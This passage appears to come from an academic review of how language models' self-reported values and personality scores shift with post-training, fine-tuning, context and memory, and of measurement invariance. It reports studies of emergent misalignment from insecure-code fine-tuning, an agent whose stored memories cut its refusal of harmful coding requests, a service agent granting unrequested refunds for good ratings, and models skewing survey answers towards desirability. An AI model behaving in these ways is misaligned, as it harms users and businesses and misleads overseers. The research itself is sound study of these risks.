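The researchers then gave the final questionnaire to 206 open-weight models from 11 organisations. Of these, 183 gave enough valid answers to score. The sample included 67 pairs of the same model before and after post-training. On a scale from 0 to 1, the permitted inner life score rose by 0.20 on average, and it rose in 62 of the 67 pairs. The distress score rose by only 0.04 on average.

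Although that average is small, individual models changed a lot, from a fall of 0.39 to a rise of 0.41. Among post-trained models, self-reported distress was lower in larger models (a correlation of −0.42 with size), while among base models it was only weakly related to size (+0.11). The researchers had not predicted this pattern, but it held up in their robustness checks.

The clearest case is Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, whose distress score fell from 0.47 to 0.08 after post-training. When the researchers asked the post-trained version to answer as a typical person, it scored 0.37 higher than when it answered as itself. The base version had shown no such gap. Post-training had changed what the model would claim about itself, though it could still produce the distress answers. An operator who saw only the score might instead conclude that the model had become calmer.

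The rise in permitted inner life should also be interpreted with caution. Plisiecki and colleagues argue that the scale measured base and post-trained models comparably because its average standardised loading was nearly the same in both (0.65 and 0.64, respectively). Similar loadings support metric invariance, but comparing means also requires equal intercepts, which they do not report testing. The answer format also differed. Base models do not follow chat prompts, so the researchers forced them to choose one of the permitted numbers, while post-trained models answered freely in a chat format.

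A greater readiness to agree may explain part of the rise. After post-training, scores rose by 0.09 to 0.20 on every group of forward-keyed distress items and fell by 0.22 on the reverse-keyed ones. A lower score on a reverse-keyed item means more agreement with it, so the models agreed more both that they become overwhelmed and that they stay calm.

The earlier formula for response bias, which averages the changes in raw agreement on forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, gives a rise in general agreement of about 0.16 to 0.21. The permitted inner life scale has 20 forward-keyed and four reverse-keyed items, so a general rise in agreement increases its score by two thirds as much ((20 − 4)/24). Response bias would therefore account for 0.10 to 0.14 of the observed increase of 0.20, or at least half. This estimate is rough and may be too high, because the reverse-keyed distress items describe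 calm and obedience to rules, which developers also train assistants to claim.

### One dimension or two

Post-training may also have changed the questionnaire's factor structure. Plisiecki and colleagues grouped the items by topic and looked for factors separately in base and post-trained models. The groups formed the two intended factors in the post-trained models but only one general factor in the 82 base models, where the distress scale loaded on it at 0.81 and the permitted inner life scale at 0.84.

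The researchers compared the loadings in the two sets of models using Tucker's congruence coefficient, which is 1 when two sets of loadings are proportional. It was 0.76 for the distress factor and 0.88 for the other. By a common rule, values from 0.85 indicate fair similarity and values above 0.95 mean the factors are effectively the same, so the other factor was only fairly similar across the two sets and the distress factor was below that level.

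If the responses had one factor before training and two afterwards, configural invariance, the lowest level of invariance, would fail. This would also undermine the comparison of distress scores, because base models would have had no separate level of distress that could rise by 0.04.

The formal analysis is less conclusive. A model with the same two factors in both groups fitted poorly in the base models (CFI 0.83, RMSEA 0.12) and only somewhat better in the post-trained ones (CFI 0.89, RMSEA 0.10). The researchers nevertheless tested whether the loadings were equal across groups and rejected equality, with chi-square rising by 37.4 on 12 degrees of freedom. Most of the difference was in the distress scale, whose average standardised loading was 0.61 in base models and 0.70 after post-training.

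A configural test of this kind would not detect merged factors. A one-factor model is a two-factor model in which the factors correlate at exactly 1. The configural model lets that correlation differ between groups, so it can fit merged factors as well as separate ones. Plisiecki and colleagues do not report a direct test, which would set the correlation to 1 in the base models and check whether the fit became worse.

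Their other figures suggest that the two properties overlapped heavily in base models without being identical. The two scores correlated at 0.52. The scales had low reliability in these models (alphas of 0.62 and 0.69), and correcting for it gives

0.52 / √(0.62 × 0.69) ≈ 0.80.

Some of that overlap is response bias. Controlling for a short index of agreement with contradictory statements reduced the observed correlation from 0.52 to 0.26 in base models and from 0.30 to 0.06 in post-trained ones. The results are therefore good evidence that post-training changed the structure of the answers, but they do not establish that configural invariance failed for the underlying constructs. The difference in answer format could also have contributed.

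### The Portrait Values Questionnaire before and after tuning

One study in this group does use Schwartz's instrument, the 40-item PVQ. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave it to four pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. They measured how much of the variation in a model's item scores depended on which of the ten values an item belonged to. Assigning the items to values at random would account for 23 per cent on average. The actual share rose from 42 per cent in the base models to 61 per cent after tuning.

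On its own, this result suggests that the model acquired more coherent values. To test that interpretation, Song and colleagues rewrote every item so that its value was harder to recognise. For example, the original item on forgiveness describes someone who finds it important to forgive, while the new version describes someone who goes to a friend's birthday a month after the friend let them down. With the rewritten items, the share was 45 per cent both before and after tuning. The increase was smaller for the rewritten items in all four pairs, but with so few pairs, even a unanimous result gives a p-value of 0.0625.

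Tuning may therefore have made the models better at answering consistently once they recognise which value an item is about. If further training had the same effect on the customer-service agent, its answers to the two benevolence items would agree more closely and its benevolence score might rise, even if it gave other people's welfare no more weight than before. An operator could check for this by including some items that don't name the value they measure.

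### Answers at the ends of the scale

Fine-tuning a finished assistant can change how it uses the answer scale. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned models from four families on examples of insecure code. Such training is known to cause harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. As a control, they fine-tuned copies of the same models on secure code. Each version of GPT-4o answered a 44-item Big Five inventory ten times as each of 100 characters, giving 44,000 ratings per version. Each version also answered a 30-item questionnaire on moral judgements as the same characters.

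| Share of answers at either end of the scale | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Five inventory (1 to 5) | 29.8% | 27.1% | 60.4% |
| Moral questionnaire (0 to 5) | 19% | 48% | 73% |

On the personality inventory, only training on insecure code pushed answers to the extremes. On the moral questionnaire, the harmless control did too, but less strongly. Harmless training data can therefore change how a model uses the response scale, and a check on one questionnaire may not hold for another.

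The insecure version could still give a number in the required format. In a control task, the model had to look up a number in a table and return it, and all three versions were right 300 times out of 300.

A mean score can hide this kind of change. If an agent answers an item with 3 and 4 equally often, and later with 1 and 6 equally often, its mean is 3.5 both times. A change in scale use can also mimic a change in values when the answers do not start at the midpoint. Suppose that the customer-service agent's average answers simply move twice as far from the midpoint of the PVQ scale, 3.5, as they were on the first day:

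| Value | First day | Eight months later |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Self-direction | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Security | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Power | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Mean of the four | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Benevolence rises by one point, as in the opening case. Centring does not help, because the overall mean has not moved. The circle of values does not help either, because power falls as benevolence rises, as it should after a real change. Reverse-keyed items would not reveal the problem either. The average answer to reverse-keyed benevolence items would fall from 2.5 to 1.5, and under the earlier formulas, the whole change would count as a change in the trait rather than bias.

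The best warning sign of a change in scale use is in the full distribution of answers. If the agent has stopped using the middle options on every value, including those its work gave it no reason to reconsider, a change in scale use is the more likely explanation, although the agent could really have come to hold stronger views about everything.

Costa and Vicente's main results come from models playing characters, so they do not directly describe an assistant answering as itself. When GPT-4o answered the moral questionnaire without a character, the insecure version rated all five areas of morality highly, including those the original had rated lower. Because the raw scores rose together, centring would remove most of the change. The same fine-tuning therefore distorted the answers differently depending on the prompt.

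### Changes in variance

The insecure version of GPT-4o also became less consistent. When it answered the same personality inventory item repeatedly as the same character, the average standard deviation of its answers was more than four times as large as before fine-tuning. For the secure control, it more than doubled. This corresponds to a failure of strict invariance, since a single answer from the fine-tuned model is a noisier measurement than one from the original. An operator would need more repetitions after such training to estimate a score with the same precision.

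Other fine-tuning has reduced variance. In *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026) trained models on about 2,100 personal essays by writers with known Big Five profiles. They then asked each model to answer a questionnaire as each of the 32 personality types formed by making every trait either high or low. The variance of the answers was 15 to 33 per cent lower than before fine-tuning. In GPT-3.5, for example, it fell from 1.80 to 1.23 under one prompt format.

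Rajput and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning makes the answers more reliable. But they calculated the variance across the 32 types, and a model that follows its instructions should answer very differently as a sociable person than as a withdrawn one. Some of the variance lost in fine-tuning may therefore have been intended differences between the types. Their accuracy results are compatible with this, because no model, before or after training, reproduced the full intended profile for more than three of the 32 types, and guessing would give one. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* describes a similar loss of variance between countries, which its subtitle attributes to post-training and survey fine-tuning.

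For one agent measured over time, less variance between repeated answers would make its score more precise, but less variance between agents with different values would make the questionnaire less sensitive, as happened to the probes during a conversation. An operator needs to know which variance fell before treating the change as an improvement.

Training can also make a model more sensitive to some details of a prompt and less sensitive to others. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how far models' choices shifted when a prompt changed one attribute of a character, such as gender or risk tolerance. It compared seven pairs of models before and after training, using 57 attributes and three kinds of task. In OLMo-3, supervised fine-tuning strengthened the effect in 157 of the 171 combinations of attribute and task, but weakened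 the effect of gender in all three tasks.

Training that multiplied every effect by the same number would resemble a doubling of all loadings, which a test of metric invariance cannot detect. The test can detect unequal changes in loadings, which resemble effects multiplied by different numbers. Zhou and colleagues found that separate multipliers predicted answers to new questions better than a single multiplier in six of the seven pairs, but the improvement was small and remained significant under their strictest test in only two pairs. The parallel with loadings is loose because they measured responses to instructions and did not fit a factor model.

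### Learning from ordinary conversations

Most of these studies used special-purpose training data. An agent that learns on the job would more likely train on records of ordinary conversations, which can also shift the positions a model expresses. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through post-training and repeatedly asked them 550 open questions on 11 topics, such as immigration. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed.

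Fine-tuning on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and an assistant, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38 in the three-billion-parameter Llama model. The probability was close to its peak after 9 per cent of the training steps. Fine-tuning the same base model on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers, raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15 and left the probability of a neutral one almost unchanged. These shifts matched the datasets, in which 72 per cent of the sampled WildChat answers were neutral and 67 per cent of the Alpaca answers were supportive. The creators of both datasets had intended them to teach general skills.

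Preference optimisation with standard datasets changed the models' positions much less. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the data, because the preferred and rejected answers in each pair usually took similar positions and differed mainly in style. When they built pairs whose answers took opposite sides, direct preference optimisation, a common method, raised support for immigration by 0.53. The change in an agent's expressed values may therefore depend more on how the answers in its training pairs differ than on how long it trains.

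This method avoids rating scales, but its results are still hard to interpret. The assistant in the WildChat conversations was GPT-3.5, which often declined to take sides. A model trained on its answers could have become more moderate about immigration or learned to answer neutrally whatever position it would otherwise express. Either change would increase the share of neutral answers.

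## Experiments with accumulated context and memory

An agent's answers can change even if nobody retrains it. The customer-service agent may have the same weights on both occasions but have accumulated eight months of conversations and notes in between. Researchers can reproduce this on a small scale by keeping a model's weights fixed, adding text to its context or memory, and comparing its answers before and after. Such experiments rule out training as the cause of a change, but they don't show whether the added text changed the model's priorities or only its way of answering.

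### Value scores after unrelated conversations

Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024), in *Stick to your Role!*, gave the 40-item PVQ to 21 models, including Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, which are now several generations old. Each model first talked with a second copy of itself, which played a human user, about grammar, a joke, a poem, history or chess. These topics should not affect values. The researchers then put each PVQ item to a separate copy of the conversation, so that no answer could influence another.

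The researchers calculated two kinds of stability. To measure rank-order stability, they had each model play 60 characters from Tolkien's books or 50 real people, and correlated the characters' scores on a value after one topic with their scores after another. Ipsative stability concerns the order of the ten values within one respondent. The earlier adolescent study called this profile stability.

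The most stable model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, had a rank-order stability of 0.43 with the Tolkien characters and 0.50 with the real people. Kovač and colleagues cite human correlations of 0.57 between the ages of 10 and 12 and 0.66 between 20 and 28, so a change of topic altered the characters' rank order more than years of growing up altered people's. Without a character to play, Mixtral had an ipsative stability of 0.84, above the human figures of 0.66 and 0.59 for the same age ranges. The base version of Llama 2 70B reached only 0.17.

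Longer conversations affected the two measures differently. As the conversation grew from 3 messages to 43, Mixtral's rank-order stability with the Tolkien characters fell from 0.42 to 0.16, while its ipsative stability stayed level. A simple model helps to explain this. If *V* is the variance between characters and *E* the chance variance in each score, the expected correlation between two topics is

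*V* / (*V* + *E*).

A fall from 0.42 to 0.16 means that *V*/*E* dropped from 0.72 to 0.19. Either the characters became much more alike, with *V* shrinking to about a quarter of its earlier value, or chance variation grew nearly fourfold. More chance variation should also have lowered ipsative stability, but it did not fall. Kovač and colleagues therefore conclude that the characters drifted towards a similar value profile, and they suspect that assistant training favours one such profile.

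This is evidence that the model gradually stopped playing its characters, not that its own values changed. The experiment also compares copies that had different conversations of equal length. It has no scores from before the conversations, so it does not measure change in one agent over time.

Neither kind of stability shows whether the agent has changed how it uses the scale. In the earlier example, the agent's answers moved twice as far from the midpoint. Its benevolence score rose by a full point, but its ipsative stability would have been perfect.

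Kovač and colleagues looked for evidence outside the questionnaire by letting the Tolkien characters give a beggar between 0 and 10 coins. In the more stable models, characters with higher benevolence scores gave more, but the correlation was below 0.3 even for Mixtral.

### Stated beliefs and actions

Recording actions alongside answers gives a better chance of telling a changed priority from a changed way of answering. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this for moral and political questions in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*. They asked a model for its position, had it complete a task that filled its context with text, and then asked again. They also gave the model tasks with a choice of tools, where each choice implied a position. For example, choosing a vegan restaurant implies some support for veganism. They used another model to classify the position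 each action reflected.

In two of the tasks, another model tried to change the tested model's position, either in a two-sided debate or through one-sided persuasion over ten rounds. These tasks used 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raised safety concerns. In the other two, the tested model read long political texts or did its own online research, then answered 51 political survey questions. The table shows the percentage of positions that changed.

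| Model | Debate: stated / action | Persuasion: stated / action | Reading: stated / action | Research: stated / action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
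| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |

Some of these changes may be due to chance. A model that picks one of two options 80 per cent of the time will give different answers on two occasions in 32 per cent of cases (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), even if nothing has changed. This matters most for the safety requests, which the researchers selected because one model accepted them and another refused, since models may well answer such borderline requests inconsistently.

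The researchers' measure of agreement, on a scale from 0 to 100, has a similar weakness because it counts movement away from the model's initial side as positive. Suppose a model answers 40 or 60 at random each time. Its second answer averages 50 whichever it gives first, so the measure shows an average shift of 10 points even though the model hasn't changed. This example can't explain GPT-5's average shifts of 27 to 36 points, but it could explain the smallest shift in the study, 8.6 points for GPT-OSS-120B.

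After reading, the models' stated positions moved towards the politics of the text, a direction that is hard to explain by chance. They moved further after conservative texts, probably because the models started out progressive and had more room to move that way.

Geng and colleagues also tested which parts of a text mattered by hiding the sentences closest in meaning to the survey topics. Conservative texts changed 90 per cent of Grok 4's positions on a smaller set of topics, both in full and with the 200 most relevant sentences hidden. They conclude that the overall framing of a text matters more than its specific information. But the 50 most relevant sentences alone also changed 90 per cent of Grok's positions, so for these texts either the most relevant sentences or the rest of the text seems to have been enough.

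Because the models' actions also changed, it is less likely that the models had changed only how they answered questions. But similar percentages for answers and actions do not show that both changed in the same cases. If 40 per cent of stated positions and 40 per cent of actions changed independently, both would have changed in only 16 per cent of cases. In the persuasion task, stated positions changed within the first few rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation continued. A questionnaire given after the early rounds and again at the end could therefore show no difference even though the agent's conduct was still changing.

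The researchers took every measurement immediately after the task, while the whole text was still in context. A model that has just conceded a point may simply be staying consistent with its last message. Most of the customer-service agent's old conversations would no longer be in its context, and only what its memory had saved from them would remain.

### Questionnaires inside a running conversation

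A questionnaire can itself add to a model's context. *CAPE* (Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of giving a 120-item Big Five inventory to seven models. In one, the model answered each item in a fresh conversation. In the other, it answered all the items in one conversation and could see its earlier answers. The researchers gave the inventory three times under each condition and counted how often a model gave an item the same score all three times. The table shows the percentages for GPT-3.5.

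| What differed between the three runs | Separate conversations | One conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.7 | 91.7 |
| Randomness setting | 40.8 | 71.7 |
| Wording of the answer options | 11.7 | 70.0 |
| Order of the answer options | 11.7 | 59.2 |

Models answered much more consistently when they could see their earlier answers. Sandhan and colleagues attribute this to the models using those answers as examples of how to respond to the next item. The scores also differed from those in separate conversations, especially for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo. For Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, the scores depended strongly on the order of the questions.

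More consistent answers are therefore not necessarily more accurate. Suppose a model's first few answers are half a point too high and the rest are shifted to match. The average of 40 items is then also half a point too high, whereas with independent errors of that size, the error in the average would typically be about 0.08 (0.5/√40). The factor model would also attribute the shared error to the construct, because it normally assumes that the residuals of different items at the same wave are independent.

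The effect of an agent's early answers on its later ones is a particular problem for comparisons over time. If the operator asks the items in the same order at both waves, the shared error cancels only if this effect is the same each time, and eight months of memory could change it. Putting each item to a separate copy of the agent, as Kovač and colleagues did, avoids the problem.

Models can also give more socially desirable answers as questionnaire items accumulate. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) found that models including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 skewed their Big Five answers towards the socially desirable end of each trait. These three models could recognise a personality survey from five randomly chosen items with over 90 per cent accuracy, and recognition seemed to go together with the bias. The bias stayed at a similar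 level when the items were paraphrased, so memorised answers are unlikely to be the cause. According to *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, the shift reached 1.2 standard deviations as items accumulated and was larger in more capable models.

A change in the number of items per conversation could therefore look like a change in values. An agent that answers 21 items in one conversation at deployment and 57 eight months later has more opportunity the second time to recognise the questionnaire and adjust its answers. Even if the questionnaires are identical, an agent with the first one in its memory may recognise the second from its opening item. Its benevolence score would then be higher from the start, and researchers could not use reverse-keyed items to find out why.

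*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) describes a questionnaire format designed to remove this incentive. The researchers obtained desirability ratings for 98 Big Five statements, then paired statements with similar ratings. The respondent chooses the statement in each pair that fits better, and neither choice makes a better impression. This approach may be harder to apply to values, because statements about helping others generally sound better than statements about being powerful. An operator may therefore find few well-matched pairs for comparing benevolence with power, a contrast central to Schwartz's theory.

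### Steady self-reports, fading conduct

The studies so far looked for changes in what models say about themselves. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) instead found that self-descriptions stayed constant while conduct appeared to change. They instructed seven models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to play a person with strong, moderate or weak symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). A fourth condition had no such instruction. They chose ADHD partly because it departs from the average person that models tend to imitate, and because clinicians already have matching questionnaires for patients and observers.

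Each model described its working day and then talked about it for 18 turns with a partner who asked simple questions and offered no opinions. After turns 6, 12 and 18, the model filled in a 12-item self-report scored from 0 to 36. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, which did not see the instructions, also rated the conversation so far on the observer version of the scale. The table gives the average scores over 1,370 conversations.

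| Instructed symptoms | Self-report, turn 6 | Self-report, turn 18 | Observers, turn 6 | Observers, turn 12 | Observers, turn 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 28.2 | 28.4 | 17.5 | 15.3 | 14.0 |
| Moderate | 16.8 | 16.8 | 13.2 | 11.7 | 10.8 |
| Weak | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| No instruction | 14.9 | 15.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

For strong symptoms, the self-report rose by 0.2 points while the observers' rating fell by 3.5, so an operator who relied on self-reports alone would have concluded that nothing had changed. The fall in the observers' rating ranged from 1.6 points for Claude to 5.5 for GPT-5.1.

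The real fall may have been larger, because each observer rating covered the whole conversation so far. If the ratings of 17.5, 15.3 and 14.0 are simple averages over all the turns read, they imply scores of about 13.1 for turns 7 to 12 and 11.4 for turns 13 to 18. On that assumption, the visible symptoms fell by about 6 points between the first third of the conversation and the last.

But the fall may also not be real. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues point out that the conversation may have moved to topics that gave the character fewer occasions to show symptoms, or that the undemanding partner may have drawn out fewer. The observers may also judge long texts differently from short ones. Agreement between them fell from 0.83 at turn 6 to 0.69 at turn 18, though part of this drop could be a statistical effect, since agreement coefficients fall when the rated items become more alike. The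 researchers found close agreement between the model observers and five psychologists, but they tested this on 20 short descriptions of a working day, not on long conversations. The observers' ratings may therefore lack measurement invariance, just as questionnaire scores may.

A simpler weakness of the self-reports is that the model could fill in the questionnaire by consulting the instruction to have strong symptoms, which was still in its context at turn 18. The self-reports also seem to have had little to do with visible behavior. Models given no instruction gave themselves about 15 points, nearly as many as models told to have moderate symptoms, while observers gave the uninstructed models between 1 and 2.

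A test of invariance would not detect this weakness. The averages and spreads of the self-reports hardly changed between turns, so equal loadings and intercepts would probably fit well. The questionnaire would have measured the same thing each time, but it might have been measuring the instruction. Similarly, if the customer-service agent's operator has told it to care about customers, it could report the same high benevolence in every wave, even if its treatment of them changed.

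### Drift in a simulated society

*Stable Personas* covers single conversations. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, described earlier, 1,238 simulated characters with World Values Survey profiles each took part in about six conversations. After each conversation, the model wrote a summary for the character's memory, including how the conversation might have affected the character's values, and later prompts included these summaries. A separate model, Gemini 3 Flash, then judged each character's values from what the character said. The profiles had two dimensions, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival (a concern with economic and physical security) to self-expression.

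Few characters drifted, at most 6.4 per cent with any model, yet the population ended up far from its intended composition:

| Share of characters | Assigned | Final, GPT-4o | Final, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Final, Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional and survival-oriented | 10.3% | 18.4% | 37.2% | 39.2% |
| Balanced on both dimensions | 19.8% | 13.0% | 7.7% | 6.6% |

The two results are compatible because they use different baselines. The researchers measured individual drift from the values a character expressed in its first two conversations, but measured the change in the population from the assigned profiles. By the strict criterion, only 32 to 45 per cent of characters expressed their assigned profile in their first two conversations. With Gemma, the traditional and survival-oriented group grew by 28.9 percentage points. If no more than 6.4 per cent of characters drifted, at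 least 22.5 of those points were already present in those conversations.

Most of the apparent change was therefore a difference between the instructions and the first answers. An operator who used the values in an agent's instructions as the baseline could report a large change that never occurred, so the baseline has to be a measurement taken at deployment.

The low drift figures are uncertain because the researchers compared the first two conversations with a history that already included them, and they make up about a third of the average history. The choice of topics could also have affected the judge's ratings. Characters discussed matters such as water limits for farmers and unemployment benefits, which might lead anyone to talk about economic security. If so, the topics would raise every character's survival rating, much as a shifted intercept would, and the balanced characters would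 appear to have moved even though their values had not.

Removing all demographic details from 82 of the characters helped the models express the assigned values, and GPT-4o's success rate rose from 44 to 71 per cent. Drift did not fall, and characters who began as traditional and balanced were still often rated as traditional and survival-oriented at the end. The demographic details therefore explain part of the initial failure to express the assigned values but not this shift, which may come from the models, the topics or the judge.

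*ValueFlow* (2026) proposes a more direct way to locate changes in a group of agents. Each time an agent acts, it answers ten yes-or-no questions about a given value. The method covers 56 values from Schwartz's first survey. Scores at every step could show where in a chain of agents a change began, and mixing positively and negatively framed questions would help to expose a general tendency to say yes. But the agents also process the questions, so frequent measurement could influence the values it is meant to track.

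### Edits to a written identity

*MicroVerse* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) used agents' revisions to their written self-descriptions as a measure of drift. The study put 25 agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, in a simulated desert where water was scarce. Each agent had a fixed initial profile of its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals, and a copy it could edit. When an agent had accumulated enough important memories, it compared the two profiles and decided whether to change the copy. The simulation also saved each agent's current profile at regular intervals.

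In nine runs of up to 300 time steps, agents added 111 moral boundaries. The largest group (27) concerned self-deception, such as "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy". Some agents with ruthless profiles added boundaries that protected others. This could be a response to hardship, but the assistant's training may also have made the ruthless role hard to maintain, or the request to compare two profiles may have implied that a change was expected.

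A second experiment varied the amount of accumulated memory needed to trigger a comparison. Over 40 time steps, five of the 25 agents revised their profiles at the lowest threshold, two at the middle one and one at the highest. The average first revision came at steps 18.6, 27.0 and 35.0, respectively. A low count may therefore mean that an agent had few opportunities to record a change. If an operator changed how often a real agent reflected on its memories, the number of revisions would change even if the agent's values did not.

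The results also depended on how the edits were coded. In one run, the ruthless agents gained nine boundaries by a simple count, but only one after the researchers merged paraphrases and kept only boundaries that protect others. Many agents also died of thirst before they could reflect, so the revisions come disproportionately from survivors.

Ng and colleagues state that they measure edits to a self-description, not underlying values. Still, an edit does change the agent's state, because the agent is given its profile before every later decision. The edit could also directly change a later questionnaire score. An agent that has written "I will protect the weak" can use that line when it rates a portrait of a helpful person, just as the models in *Stable Personas* could use their instructions. The researchers leave the question of whether the agent would then protect anyone for later work.

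### Memory and conduct

*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that memory can change what agents do while their weights stay fixed. Eight models received notes about a user's private habits and then a professional task to which those habits were irrelevant. For example, a note that the user skims novels has no bearing on whether an agent should choose quick or thorough validation for a large product catalogue. Yet such notes shifted 38 to 83 per cent of critical settings towards worse values, compared with 5 to 12 per cent for neutral notes of similar length and detail.

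The researchers selected scenarios that produced strong effects, so these rates do not apply to ordinary use. But the control with neutral notes shows that the content of the memories caused most of the change, not the added text itself. The same control would be useful for questionnaires. An operator could test an agent with its real memory, with neutral memories of the same length and with no memories, then compare the scores.

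Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found a large drop in refusals without any hostile or unusual memories. A coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through three rounds of ordinary programming problems and stored the strategies it had learned. Its refusal rate for harmful coding requests then fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent, and the rate of successful attacks rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. The study compared the agent with stored strategies to one with no memory, so some of the effect could come from adding any text to the context, regardless of its content.

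Shao and colleagues also describe a case close to the opening example, in which a service agent whose memory links refunds with good feedback begins to offer refunds that nobody requested. This change could reflect greater benevolence towards customers or a habit that earns good ratings at the company's expense, and a higher benevolence score would not distinguish between the two.

### The missing test of invariance

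As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested configural, metric or scalar invariance in one agent before and after its memory grew. Studies of context and memory compare average scores, correlations or the share of changed answers, and tests of invariance compare groups of simulated respondents.

*In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) tested invariance between simulated men and women. Constraining loadings to be equal lowered CFI by only 0.001, but also constraining intercepts lowered it by a further 0.021, about twice the usual limit. These results supported metric invariance but gave little support for scalar invariance, so comparing the two groups' average scores would have been doubtful. The study did not retest the same simulated people later.

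The closest test is in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026). A digital twin here is a model that answers as a particular real person, based on information about them. Zhang and Ma varied how much information the model received, from basic demographics or the person's written memories of the COVID-19 pandemic to a full set of earlier survey answers. They treated the Big Five items as a network and checked whether the same items clustered together and whether each item was equally strongly tied to its cluster. These checks correspond to configural and metric invariance.

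In one of the two datasets, the five clusters of items mostly stayed the same for each model whatever information it received, except for GPT-OSS-120B. In the dataset with written memories, items from different traits were mixed within clusters. The strength of the ties between items varied less across conditions with similarly rich information, and differed mainly when the model received only demographics or memories. A model's context can therefore change how a questionnaire's items relate to one another, even when the weights and the simulated people stay the same.

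Zhang and Ma did not test intercepts, so their results cannot justify comparing average scores between conditions. Their models also imitated people, using those people's memories, and the answers varied because the people differed. The customer-service agent instead answers as itself, with memories from its own work.

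## Tests against behaviour and other outside evidence

Suppose an operator ran the missing test on the customer-service agent and found equal loadings and intercepts at both waves. The two benevolence scores would be comparable but, as with the self-reported ADHD symptoms, they might not match behaviour, because they might reflect only the operator's instructions. The operator would need evidence of how the agent treats customers to learn whether a higher score goes with more considerate conduct.

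Psychologists have outside evidence for self-reports from people. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026), which describes models by their behaviour, explains that self-report rests on two premises. The first is that people know their own dispositions reasonably well and want their reports to match their behaviour. The second is that their scores predict what they later do. Long-term studies have linked Big Five scores to mortality, divorce and occupational attainment. Neither premise can be assumed for language models without new evidence.

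### A stable relation between score and behaviour

An operator who uses a score to forecast conduct needs agents with the same score to behave alike, on average, at every wave. If *x* is the score, *y* a measure of behaviour and *t* the wave, the requirement is

F(*y* | *x*, *t*) = F(*y* | *x*).

Psychometricians distinguish measurement invariance, which concerns the link between the construct and the answers, from predictive invariance, which concerns the link between the score and behaviour. Olivera Aguilar (2010), in *A Study of Statistical Power and Type I Errors*, notes proofs that the two hold together only under certain conditions, although researchers had earlier assumed that if one held, so did the other. Guenole and Brown (2014) point to a well-developed literature on the same subject under the name "relational equivalence".

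A short calculation shows how the two can separate. Suppose that measurement is invariant, that one more unit of benevolence always raises helpful behaviour by β, and that the score has reliability ρ, the share of its variance across agents that comes from benevolence. If κ is the agents' average benevolence at a given wave, the best linear prediction of behaviour from the score is

E(*y* | *x*) = βρ*x* + β(1 − ρ)κ.

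The average κ matters because scores contain error. The best estimate of an agent's benevolence therefore lies between its own score and the average of all agents. When that average rises, the estimate for any given score rises too.

Suppose average benevolence rises by one point between the first and second waves, and each point raises the share of cases in which an agent does more than the customer asked by 10 percentage points. With a reliability of 0.57, the human average for the PVQ-21, this share would be 4.3 percentage points higher among agents that score 5 at the second wave than among agents that scored 5 at the first. An operator might conclude that the questionnaire had lost its calibration, although the measurement had not changed. With a reliability of 0.95, the gap would be only 0.5 percentage points.

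Conversely, if average benevolence rose but the relation between score and behaviour stayed the same, something else must have changed to compensate. In this example, a rise of 0.75 points in the score's intercept would be enough. An unchanged relation therefore does not prove measurement invariance.

The relation between questionnaire scores and behaviour can also change for reasons outside the questionnaire. If the company halves its refund budget, an equally benevolent agent will give fewer refunds.

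Structural equation models help separate these cases because they estimate the path from construct to behaviour separately from the link between construct and items. *Value–Action Alignment in Large Language Models under Privacy–Prosocial Conflict* (Chen, Yu and Hu, 2026) fitted such a model to the answers of ten language models, each of which completed three questionnaires 100 times. In people, concern for privacy lowers willingness to share personal data for public health, and concern for others raises it. Many of the language models had average scores close to human ones, but only some showed both relations. GPT-4o came closest, with an average probability of about 0.90 that each path had the same direction as in people.

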